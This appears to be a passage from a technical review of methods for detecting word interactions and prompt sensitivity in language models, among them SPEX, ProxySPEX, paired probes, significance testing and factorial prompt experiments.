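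At least if synonyms behave like masks, the results also rule out the simplest reading of SPEX's finding, that the error needs all four words, because the model still answered wrongly when "trolley" was replaced. The table compares simple rules for when the model goes wrong. Its last column gives the zero–one coefficient on all four words, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0.

| The error needs | "Trolley" replaced | "Pulling" and "lever" replaced | All four replaced | Fourth-order coefficient |
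|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four words | Right | Right | Right | +1 |
| At least two of the four | Wrong | Wrong | Right | +3 |
| At least one of the four | Wrong | Wrong | Right | −1 |
| Both "pulling" and "lever" | Wrong | Right | Right | 0 |
| Reported result | Mostly wrong | Not reported | Almost always right | Positive |

Only the second rule fits everything reported. Perhaps the model recognises the familiar puzzle from any two of its usual words. This explanation is a guess based on three facts, and the fourth rule would also fit if SPEX's coefficient were an artefact of masking.

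Masking a word may well affect the model differently from replacing it with a synonym. Masking "trolley" removes the vehicle from the story, while "tram" keeps it and changes only the wording. SHAP's scores concern masking, so they aren't necessarily wrong just because "tram" didn't help. Another problem is that "lever" occurs not only twice in the scenario but also in the question, which SPEX never masks. If the experimenters changed "lever" to "handle" only in the scenario, the model would have been asked about a lever that the scenario no longer mentioned. Butler and colleagues don't say whether they also changed the question, and they report no control in which they replaced four other words.

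Kang and colleagues ran a more direct check on a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, which answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials. SPEX scored many individual words in the sentence about stretching as harmful, whereas SHAP scored "pulling" and "lever" as harmful and the words around them as helpful. Deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports SPEX's scores for the sentence but does not test an interaction.

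### How SPEX finds an interaction

SPEX masks words in a prompt by replacing each with a placeholder for an unknown word, then computes a single number from the model's output for each masked prompt. For the trolley problem, this number was the log probability of "True" minus the log probability of "False". When a model writes a longer answer, SPEX measures how probable the original answer remains after the masking.

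Let $m_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. SPEX writes the output as

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{m \cdot k}\, F(k),$$

where each $k$ stands for a set of words and $m \cdot k$ counts how many of them are present. The numbers $F(k)$ are the Walsh–Fourier coefficients described earlier, with the sign reversed for odd orders. The trolley scenario has 47 words, so there are about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ coefficients. SPEX assumes that all but a few hundred are close to zero, and its difficulty is finding the large ones without testing every set.

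It does this through deliberate *aliasing*, choosing masks that add many coefficients together. Suppose the tester masks either both words of a two-word prompt or neither. Half the sum of the two outputs is $F(\varnothing) + F(12)$, and half their difference is $F(1) + F(2)$, so two queries group the four coefficients into two sums. Engineers normally try to avoid this mixing, as Victor and Shapley did when they chose frequencies whose sums and differences never coincided. SPEX uses it and separates the coefficients afterwards.

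For a longer prompt, eight imaginary switches can each control a random half of the words. Flipping a switch masks its words that are present and restores those that are masked. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masked prompts, and a Fourier transform of the model's outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients. Each of the $2^{47}$ coefficients contributes to exactly one sum. If only 100 coefficients are large, about two-thirds of them will be the only large one in their sum. SPEX uses three random assignments of words to switches, which gives each large coefficient about a 97% chance of being the only large one in at least one of its sums.

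To find which words are responsible for a large sum, SPEX *shifts* the masks by flipping the same group of words in all of them. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the coefficient's words, and otherwise stays the same. In the two-word prompt, flipping the first word gives the two prompts that contain exactly one word. The sum $F(1) + F(2)$ becomes $-F(1) + F(2)$. If the sum changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the coefficient belongs to the first word.

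Flipping every word in turn would identify the set but take 47 shifts. SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code used in digital communications, and needs only 35. The pattern of sign changes encodes the set of words, and the code can recover the set even if noise causes some signs to be misread. The basic decoder works only if the words in the interaction and the misread signs total at most five, so it can tolerate one misread sign for a four-word interaction like the one in the trolley prompt. Kang and colleagues use an improved decoder that also accounts for how clear each sign is.

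After SPEX decodes a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching sums in the other two wirings. This may leave another coefficient alone in its sum, where SPEX can decode it, and the process repeats until no more can be decoded. The recovered coefficients form a surrogate that predicts the model's output for any mask. Since SPEX fixes all its masks in advance, the queries can run in parallel. For a prompt of this length, the main setting uses 3 wirings × 256 masks × 36 versions (the original and 35 shifts), or 27,648 queries.

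### Boosted trees and hierarchy

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by assuming more about the interactions. It masks words at random, records the outputs and fits *gradient-boosted trees*, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. A tree might check whether "never" is present and, if so, whether "fails" is present. A path that checks several words can represent an interaction among them. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, without further queries, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and image captions.

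Trees work well here if the interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that an important set of words usually has important subsets. Butler and colleagues tested this on the largest coefficients that SPEX had found for a sample of reviews and captioned images. They removed one word (or image patch) at a time from each coefficient's set, and more than 80% of the time the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest.

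Part of this hierarchy comes from the coding. A pure four-way AND has no effect until all four words are present, but in plus–minus coding all 16 of its coefficients have the same size, so it passes the test perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't mean that restoring a smaller group of words to a fully masked prompt changes the output. It does mean that trees have lower-order effects to guide their splits. A tree splits first on a word that changes the average output, and under random masking each word of an AND does.

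In a parity function, no single word has an average effect, so the trees have no signal to guide their fit. Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten random five-word parities, and the trees did poorly. ProxySPEX could also miss such an interaction in a language model.

ProxySPEX also calculates the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP, which can estimate the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees and add them back. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the correction is noisy, and for interactions up to order $k$ among $n$ inputs, they recommend it only when the number of queries is much larger than $n^{k-1}$ or there are fewer than 30 inputs. For a fourth-order interaction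 among 47 words, $n^{k-1}$ is about 104,000. Testing the four suspected words directly takes 16 prompts, one for each combination of present and masked words, with the other words left in place.

### Tests against single-word methods

Kang and colleagues compared methods by fitting each one to masked prompts and measuring how well it predicted the model's outputs for 10,000 new random masks. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variance in those outputs that the method explains. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the sentiment of film reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B for two sets of questions about texts, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP involves counting and arithmetic, and HotpotQA requires facts from several articles. The inputs were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. LIME, the single-word method in the table, fits a weighted sum of the inputs that are present.

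| Task and number of inputs | Single inputs (LIME) | Single inputs and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | not run | 0.63 |

Interactions matter, since both methods in the table that include them beat LIME wherever they ran, but most of the gain comes from pairs. For inputs of 32 to 63 words or sentences, adding pairs raised the score by 0.15 to 0.24. SPEX added at most another 0.05, and on HotpotQA it scored slightly lower than the pairwise method. SPEX's larger advantage on short HotpotQA prompts suggests interactions among three or more sentences, and including third- and fourth-order terms raised the conventional method's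 score there from 0.63 to 0.84. On long inputs, SPEX can run where the conventional methods can't, because they have to list every pair.

SHAP scored below zero on most of these tests, worse than predicting the average output every time. But SHAP values are meant to divide up the difference in output between the full and the fully masked prompt, not to predict the output for partly masked prompts. These tests therefore don't measure SHAP fairly, and LIME is the better comparison.

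HotpotQA also allows a check against human judgement, because annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks which day of the week a magazine comes out, and identifies the magazine only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. The answer requires three sentences out of 128, and SPEX's strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly those three. Over the whole set, according to Kang and colleagues, SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the annotations 6 to 9 percentage points better than those of competing third-order methods, though no method recovered much more than 30%. A low score isn't necessarily an error, because a model may use different sentences from the ones a human reader needs.

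ProxySPEX's main competitor was the LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero and, in these tests, included no interactions. ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% better on average across four datasets, and the gap widened with more queries as the LASSO stopped improving. Butler and colleagues then used each method to choose which inputs to remove to change the model's output most. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output by over 20% more than removing the LASSO's. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of the queries to reach the same accuracy as SPEX, but it was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for a larger model that matches images with captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

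### What paired probes would have found

Suppose the wrong answer did need all four words. A tester who starts from a fully masked scenario and adds words in pairs or triples would not see the error, because no pair or triple completes the set. Starting from the full prompt, removing any one of the four words corrects the answer, so single probes are enough to identify them. Removing two gives the same result as removing one, so the interaction of each pair is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The tester would find six interacting pairs but could not tell from these alone that they belong to one four-way interaction. Five more prompts, four with three words removed and one with all four removed, would complete the 16 combinations and show whether they do.

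If any two of the four words are enough to produce the error, the results reverse. Removing one or two words from the full prompt leaves at least two, so the error remains. Adding any two words to the masked scenario produces the error, and each pair has an interaction of 1. A tester who doesn't know the rule therefore needs both baselines.

Random masks are a compromise. Regressing the outputs on single and pair terms would find traces of the four-way AND, because each of its six pairs has a coefficient of 1/16 in plus–minus coding. These coefficients are small and would be easy to miss among the effects of 43 other words. Kang and colleagues recommend this kind of regression, with terms up to a chosen order, when the prompt is short enough to list all the terms.

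Testing all pairs from one baseline takes one query for the baseline, one for each word and one for each pair. The table compares this with SPEX at its main setting and with ProxySPEX at its largest setting, which uses $8n\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ words.

| Words | All pairs, one baseline | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (the trolley scenario) | 1,129 | 27,648 | 2,089 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 31,488 | 5,315 |
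| 1,000 | 500,501 | 43,008 | 79,726 |

Butler and colleagues say SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 inputs, a rougher figure than the 31,488 that Kang and colleagues list for prompts of that length. With either figure, paired probes need the fewest queries for the trolley scenario, and they need fewer than SPEX even when run from both baselines. At 100 words they need about as many queries as ProxySPEX, and at 1,000 they need too many to be practical.

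The number of queries SPEX needs hardly grows with prompt length because it always sorts the coefficients into the same number of sums. This is an advantage only if longer prompts do not have many more important interactions. ProxySPEX's query count grows slightly faster than the number of words, so at 1,000 words its largest setting takes more queries than SPEX, although smaller settings are available.

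Paired probes measure each interaction exactly at the chosen baseline, apart from random variation in the outputs. SPEX and ProxySPEX instead estimate averages over prompts with about half the words missing, and can find interactions among more than two words. In the trolley case, a tester who began with the 47 single removals and then tried pairs would have had a fair chance of finding the four words with a small fraction of the queries SPEX used, but only if the error followed the all-four rule.

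### How sparse the interactions are

Both methods assume *sparsity*, meaning that few coefficients are large. The best evidence for it is still Kang and colleagues' exhaustive test of models with about 20 inputs, because that test didn't rely on assumptions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how further training on example answers changes language models, also found that a small fraction of interactions were large and most were close to zero.

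The evidence is weaker for longer prompts. SPEX represented reviews of 32 to 63 words with an average of 150 coefficients, and reviews of more than 1,000 words with an average of only 82. It produces short lists of low-order interactions partly because it has only 768 sums in which to find coefficients, and its settings largely prevent it from finding interactions among more than five words. The accuracy of its predictions is better evidence, and it fell from 1.00 for the shortest reviews to 0.71 for the longest. The remaining 29% of the variance could come from many small interactions, a few that SPEX missed, or errors in the coefficients it found.

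Random masks also make interactions among many words hard to detect. Suppose ten words together change the output by 1, and losing any of them removes the effect. A random mask keeps all ten about once in a thousand prompts. The interaction contributes 1/256 as much variance as a single word with an effect of the same size, so a surrogate could omit it and still have an $R^2$ above 0.99. But the actual prompt contains all ten words, so the interaction has its full effect there.

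Butler, in *Scalable Attribution and Selection for Machine Learning via Spectral Methods*, names an AND or OR of $d$ words as a case in which sparsity fails. It is one simple rule but has $2^d$ coefficients in plus–minus coding, or 1,024 for ten words. The trolley interaction, with four words and at most 16 coefficients, is within SPEX's range, but an error that depends on a dozen details of a prompt at once might not be.

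### Masked prompts as unnatural inputs

With half its words masked at random, the start of the trolley scenario might read "A ___ trolley ___ heading ___ from five ___ ___ are ___." Language models' training data contains little text like this. An interaction estimated from thousands of such prompts may depend on how the models handle damaged text, and may not exist in ordinary prompts. The sweep through heights and weights had the same problem, because it included combinations that no patient has. Butler lists keeping altered inputs close to natural ones as a key challenge for this kind of research.

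A high $R^2$ doesn't resolve the objection, because the masks used for testing are as unnatural as those used for fitting. A model's response to a masked prompt is still a fact about the model, and an interaction is always relative to some baseline. But someone who wants to know why GPT-4o mini answered "false" is asking about the full prompt and others like it, not about prompts with 23 words missing.

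Staying close to the full prompt helps more. LIME gives extra weight to masks that leave most words in place, and paired removals take out at most two. But such tests miss any error that persists until three or four words are gone, as under the any-two rule. Masking whole sentences, as in the HotpotQA tests, keeps the text grammatical but doesn't show which words within a sentence matter. The agreement with human annotators on the Rainsford question is some evidence that interactions found this way can reflect how the model uses the text.

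The choice of replacement also affects what the test measures. In the genomic models, replacing a letter worked better than masking it. The equivalent for words is to substitute a synonym or another word that fits the sentence. Comparing "trolley" with a blank measures the effect of mentioning a vehicle, while comparing it with "tram" measures the effect of the word "trolley" itself. The synonym is therefore the better test of whether the model recognises a famous puzzle by its vocabulary.

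Researchers can then use SPEX's masks to choose which words to test, and test them with natural replacements. Using either the original or a synonym for each of the four trolley words gives 16 readable prompts, provided the question changes along with the scenario. Four of these prompts are enough to complete Butler and colleagues' comparison, and Butler and colleagues have already described two of the three altered prompts.

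## Prompt sensitivity tests on language models with noisy outputs

Language models usually pick each word at random according to the probabilities they calculate, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered the altered trolley problem wrongly in 92.1% of runs and correctly in the rest. A tester who changes a prompt and sees a new answer can't tell from one run whether the change caused it. The same randomness affects all four responses in a paired probe.

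### A single probe with a significance test

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses the problem for single probes. Its method, *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, collects $k$ outputs from the original prompt and $k$ from the changed one. An embedding model converts each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the outputs are. The tester then compares the similarities among the original outputs, which reflect chance variation, with those between original and changed outputs, which also reflect any effect of the change. The effect size $\omega$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of similarities, which is zero when they are identical.

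With a limited number of outputs, $\omega$ is above zero even if the change does nothing. To find out how large it gets by chance, the tester pools all $2k$ outputs, splits them at random into two groups of $k$, and recalculates $\omega$. Repeating this $B$ times gives the *null distribution*, the values to expect if the change has no effect. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random splits with } \omega \text{ at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}.$$

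The reshuffling needs no new queries. It shuffles the outputs and not the similarities, because two similarities that share an output aren't independent.

Rauba and colleagues put a role instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question and tested nine models with eight roles. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the other four, which included a comedian and a child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect at the 5% level, while the other roles had a significant effect in five of eight tests. For the seven smaller models, medical roles had a significant effect in 7 of 28 tests and the other roles in 6 of 28. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust.

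The choice of embedding model can reverse such a result. In a repeat of the role test, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. A significant result shows that a change is detectable, but not that it matters to a patient. A second experiment addressed this more directly by making some changes that should not alter a recommendation, such as the patient's name, and others that should, such as cholesterol level, and counting how often the test detected each kind. Phi-3 did best when the acceptable rate of false alarms was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best when it was 5%.

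The method does not extend directly to pairs, because $\omega$ measures how much the outputs change but not in which direction. Suppose one change makes the model recommend a drug more often and another makes it recommend the drug less often by the same amount. With both changes, the outputs resemble the original ones. The effects add up to zero, so there is no interaction, but the interaction formula gives a negative number because $\omega$ is positive for each change alone and near zero for both together. A paired probe needs a score that can move in either direction, such as the share of answers that recommend the drug.

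Reshuffling doesn't work as a test for interactions either. Shuffling outputs among all four prompts tests whether the changes have any effect, but two changes can have large effects without interacting. A simple alternative is to calculate the interaction from the four average scores and compare it with its standard error.

### The cost of noise

Suppose each output's score varies around its prompt's average with variance $\sigma^2$, and the tester queries each prompt $n$ times. The estimated effect of a single probe is the difference between two averages, so its variance is $2\sigma^2/n$. The estimated interaction between two probes combines four averages, so its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the single effect requires twice as many prompts and twice as many queries per prompt, or four times as many queries in total.

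If the score is pass or fail and the pass rates are near one half, $\sigma^2$ is about 1/4. A standard error of 5 percentage points then takes 400 queries for a single probe and 1,600 for an interaction. If the interaction is half as large as the single effect, detecting it as reliably takes 6,400 queries.

The four prompts used to estimate the interaction also measure the average effect of each change, so the extra queries serve both purposes. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, a historical review from 2026, recounts a related point by the statistician Frank Yates, that the effect of one factor with the other held fixed has $\sqrt2$ times the standard error of that factor's average effect. The interaction is the difference between two of these fixed-setting effects, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect.

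The fourfold increase in queries applies to a pair tested alone. Testing all pairs of 50 prompt features takes 1,276 prompts: the baseline, 50 single changes and 1,225 pairs. Every interaction estimate uses the baseline response, and 49 of them use each single-change response. Querying the baseline and single-change prompts ten times as often as the pairs adds only 36% to the total number of queries, but cuts the variance of each estimate from $4\sigma^2/n$ to $1.3\sigma^2/n$. The extra baseline queries also reduce the error that all the estimates share. If the measured baseline pass rate is 5 points too high by chance, all 1,225 estimates are 5 points too high.

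### False discoveries among 1,225 pairs

If none of the 1,225 pairs interact, a 5% significance threshold flags about 61 of them. The *Bonferroni correction*, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, divides the threshold by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The threshold would be 0.00004 for the 1,225 pairs and 0.0007 for the 72 tests in the role experiment, where at most two of the 18 significant results would remain significant.

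According to the sample-size formula from Rauba and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires only about three times as many queries at the stricter threshold for 1,225 tests as at the threshold for one.

A tester who wants a list of candidates can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $r$-th with $qr/1225$, where $q$ is the acceptable share. It finds the largest $r$ for which the p-value is below this limit and flags the first $r$ pairs. With $q$ at 10%, flagging 20 pairs requires the twentieth p-value to be below 0.0016, which is 40 times the Bonferroni threshold.

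The procedure's guarantee holds when tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation, but interaction estimates that share a baseline and single-change responses may not meet either condition. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but its p-value thresholds are about 7.7 times stricter for 1,225 tests. Retesting the flagged pairs with fresh queries is also useful because the original estimates tend to be too large, since pairs are flagged partly because chance exaggerated their interactions.

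### AND–OR interactions in 50 open models

Sampling noise disappears if the tester can read the probability of each answer directly, as with open models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, did this for 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They presented every question in five templates that differed only in formatting, such as "Answers:" versus "ANSWERS:", or "A." versus "A)". Within each template, they masked every combination of the words in the question and its options, and recorded the log odds of the correct answer. One question, about which of four animals does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the options, so it takes 8,192 masked prompts per template and 40,960 across all five.

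They describe the outputs with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction contributes only when all its words are present, as with "green" and "hand" in the idiom for a beginner. An OR interaction contributes when at least one of its words is present, as with "terrible" and "awful" in a bad review. If $T$ is the set of unmasked words, the log odds are

$$v(T) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq S \subseteq T} I_S^{\text{AND}} + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \varnothing} I_S^{\text{OR}}.$$

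The AND terms alone, calculated with the Möbius transform, could reproduce every output. Adding OR terms can make the description shorter, because an OR of ten words takes one OR term but 1,023 AND terms. With both kinds of term, there are about twice as many coefficients as outputs, so many descriptions fit equally well. Qin and colleagues choose the one whose coefficients have the smallest total size.

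That rule does not always choose between two descriptions. The function $a + b$ has no interaction, so a paired probe of it returns zero. But $a + b$ also equals the AND of $a$ and $b$ plus their OR, and the coefficients have a total size of 2 in both descriptions. An AND–OR interaction is therefore not always evidence that a paired probe would find an interaction.

To measure sensitivity, Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions and keep those whose size is above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 under either of two templates. Their *interaction-based prompt sensitivity* (IPS) is the average of

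$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

over these interactions, pairs of templates and questions, where $I$ and $I'$ are the values under the two templates. The score is 0 for an interaction that stays the same and 2 for one that vanishes or changes sign. In the question about eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched one model's answer from right to wrong. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" hardly moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, and scores 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06 and scores 2.

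Scores for the 50 models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These scores are high, since a model would score 1.27 if every interaction shrank to less than a quarter of its size. However, the measure weights weak and strong interactions equally, and weak ones are easier to change by a large percentage.

Even when two templates gave the same answer, most of the interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Measures based only on outputs miss this. The sensitivity score in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, for example, measures how much a model's predictions change across rephrasings, so it would be zero here. Models with lower IPS also tended to answer more consistently across templates, which is some evidence that IPS measures something relevant. But the interactions come mostly from heavily masked questions, so a model whose interactions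 are unstable may still be reliable on complete questions.

### Four factors and the role of low orders

Qin and colleagues identify four factors associated with lower sensitivity: further training on instructions, larger size, a *dense* architecture and worked examples in the prompt. A dense model uses all its weights for every input, whereas a *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its subnetworks for each input. The table gives one comparison for each of the first three factors.

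| Factor | Less sensitive model | IPS | More sensitive model | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | Qwen3-4B, instruct | 1.48 | Qwen3-4B, base | 1.58 |
| Size | Llama 2 70B, chat | 1.43 | Llama 2 7B, chat | 1.69 |
| Dense architecture | Qwen3-4B, instruct | 1.48 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 1.58 |

The Qwen models in the last row use similar numbers of weights per input, about 4 billion and 3 billion. The trends have exceptions. Sensitivity hardly changed between the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and instruction training slightly raised the score of the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE.

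For the fourth factor, most of the reduction usually came with the first worked example. The few-shot prompts that Qin and colleagues print also begin with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter. Their zero-shot templates lack this instruction, so it could account for some of the reduction. A prompt with the instruction but no example would separate the two effects.

Low-order interactions, which Qin and colleagues define as those involving up to a third of the words, were the most stable, and high-order interactions were the least stable. All four factors mainly stabilised the low-order interactions. Qin and colleagues find this surprising because these interactions were already the most stable, and they infer that models learn stable low-order interactions more easily.

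The arithmetic of AND coefficients could produce much the same pattern, because they are zero–one coefficients, whose errors grow with their order. If a new template shifted every output by an independent random amount, the twelve-word coefficient would typically change 32 times as much as the two-word one. At high orders, the changes from these random shifts could be much larger than the real interactions. Because IPS measures relative change, the score would then stay high at those orders even in a model with smaller shifts, and any improvement would appear mainly at low orders. Applying IPS to outputs with artificial random shifts would show how much of the pattern this effect explains.

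Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrased and reordered instructions in open-ended tasks, mainly on Llama 2 models, and the main findings still held. To limit the number of masks in these tasks, they left common words unmasked and merged related words into phrases.

### Word pairs marked by people

None of these tests has a known set of correct interactions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) compared its scores with human judgement on 21 prompts, each with two to four marked pairs of interacting tokens (words or pieces of words). The eight models were the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

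They started from AttnLRP, which traces a model's output back through its layers and gives each input token a score. A *meta-attribution* measures how much one token's score depends on whether another token is present, averaged over different selections of the remaining tokens. Meta-attributions are directional, so the effect of "pulmonary" on the score of "embolism" can differ from the reverse effect. Because AttnLRP uses the network's internal values, this is not a black-box test.

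One prompt was about whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest. The single-token scores were highest for "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while "honey" and "butter" had a strong pair score. In a radiology report, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A list of single-token scores can't show these relationships. Some other strong pairs were less informative, such as the two tokens that make up "summarize".

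The overall comparison measured recall, the share of human-marked pairs that a method ranked among its strongest few per cent. Baniecki and colleagues found no significant differences between model sizes. Pre-trained and instruction-tuned models did differ, which they attribute to the pre-trained models misunderstanding some prompts.

Two choices in the scoring favour the meta-attributions. The single-token method scores a pair by adding its two token scores, signs included, so a pair of important tokens with opposite signs can rank near the bottom. Baniecki and colleagues chose this scoring to show what single-token scores miss. The meta-attribution method takes the larger of a pair's two directional scores and ranks it against all the directional scores. If those scores were independent random numbers, 19% of pairs would reach the top 10%, compared with 10% for the single-token method.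 A pair's two real scores are probably correlated, which would reduce the advantage.

Baniecki and colleagues call the language-model analysis a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour. A paired probe could be one such test. Either honey or butter makes the recipe unsuitable for vegans, so a model that answers correctly should still answer "no" when only one is replaced with a vegan ingredient, and "yes" when both are. If "no" counts as 1 and "yes" as 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, as for a logical OR.

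### Log odds, probabilities and pass/fail scores

Suppose the log odds of a correct answer are −4, and each of two changes to the prompt adds 3. With both changes the log odds are 2, so the interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−1) + (−4) = 0. The probabilities are 0.018 with neither change, 0.269 with either one and 0.881 with both, so the interaction in probability is 0.36. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines. Its last column assumes that the model always gives its most likely answer, so it passes when the probability is above one half.

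| Baseline log odds | Probability with neither change | With either one | With both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.119 | +0.11 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | +0.36 | +1 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.982 | −0.36 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.999 | −0.23 | 0 |

The effects of the two changes add exactly in log odds in every row, but pass/fail scoring makes them look like a logical AND in the second row, like an OR in the third, and irrelevant in the other two. Conversely, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 have no interaction, but their log odds have an interaction of −0.50.

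Probability is the right scale for questions about consequences, such as how many more wrong answers users will see if a product combines two instructions. Log odds are better for asking whether a model combines two pieces of evidence independently, since independent evidence adds on that scale. But log odds can exaggerate trivial effects, because a rise in probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million is a large change in log odds. As with the protein measurements, some interactions remain under any strictly increasing rescaling, for example when one change has an effect only if the other is present.

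Sampling makes log odds harder to estimate. With a true probability of 0.018, there is a 40% chance that 50 outputs contain no correct answer, which makes the estimated log odds minus infinity. Even with 1,000 outputs for each prompt in the example, the baseline accounts for about three quarters of the variance of the log-odds interaction. The assumption of equal noise fails, so the tester should query the baseline more than the other prompts.

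### Factorial tests of prompts

A *factorial* test extends the paired probe by trying every combination of several factors. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied three features of coding prompts: output format (free, JSON or XML), persona (none, generic developer or senior developer) and urgency (none, moderate or extreme). They ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five older OpenAI models, one answer per problem.

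For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, combining three constraints lowered the pass rate by 3 to 12 percentage points more than expected from their separate effects. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, or 20 problems, for GPT-4o mini with JSON, a senior persona and moderate urgency. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect, and structured formats improved o3-mini's results. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that testing one feature at a time can't predict how a model handles prompts that combine them.

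They call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the three separate effects, so the shortfall also includes the interactions between pairs. The interaction between JSON and the persona alone might account for all 12.2 points. The 27 combinations include prompts with two constraints, so the data can separate the pairwise interactions from the three-way one.

The formula also counts the baseline twice, and all eight triple combinations use the same baseline. If the plain prompt by chance solved three fewer problems than it usually would, all eight interactions would be 3.7 points too negative. The paper uses McNemar's significance test, which compares results on the same problems under two prompts. It can show that a combined prompt does worse than a prompt with a single constraint, but it does not test the interaction.

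Pass/fail scoring could produce such a shortfall without any interaction in log odds. If a model solves a problem with log odds of 2.5 and each of three constraints subtracts 1, it still passes with any two constraints and fails with all three. The failure affects anyone who uses the combined prompt, but it would not show that the constraints interfere with each other inside the model.

Grading software can also create apparent effects. Jadhav and colleagues found that JSON answers often contained line breaks in a form that brought pass rates close to zero unless their program corrected it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues use seven models and six benchmarks to ask more broadly how much reported prompt sensitivity comes from evaluation methods.

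Other recent factorial tests vary the components around a model instead of the wording of its prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before answering, and tests all 28 pairs of eight design choices using 167 configurations. Its main interaction, between query augmentation and an agentic gate, has a p-value below 0.001, under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018 for 28 tests. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) measures interactions on the probability scale, and detected them between the search model and the language model for only one outcome, whether the retrieved documents supported the answers.

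A tester can also run only a chosen fraction of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies five optional ingredients in training small language models. There are 32 possible combinations, but it trains models on only the 16 with an odd number of ingredients, and estimates all five single effects and ten pair effects from them. Each pair's estimated effect is mixed with the three-way effect of the other three ingredients, so these pair estimates are reliable only if three-way effects are small.

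Testing only half of the combinations saves a lot of computation when each one requires training a model. It saves less when the combinations are prompts with noisy outputs, because the precision of a pair's average interaction depends on the total number of queries. If the noise is equal, 16 prompts with 100 queries each give the same standard error as 32 prompts with 50 queries each, but the full set of 32 also separates pair effects from three-way effects.
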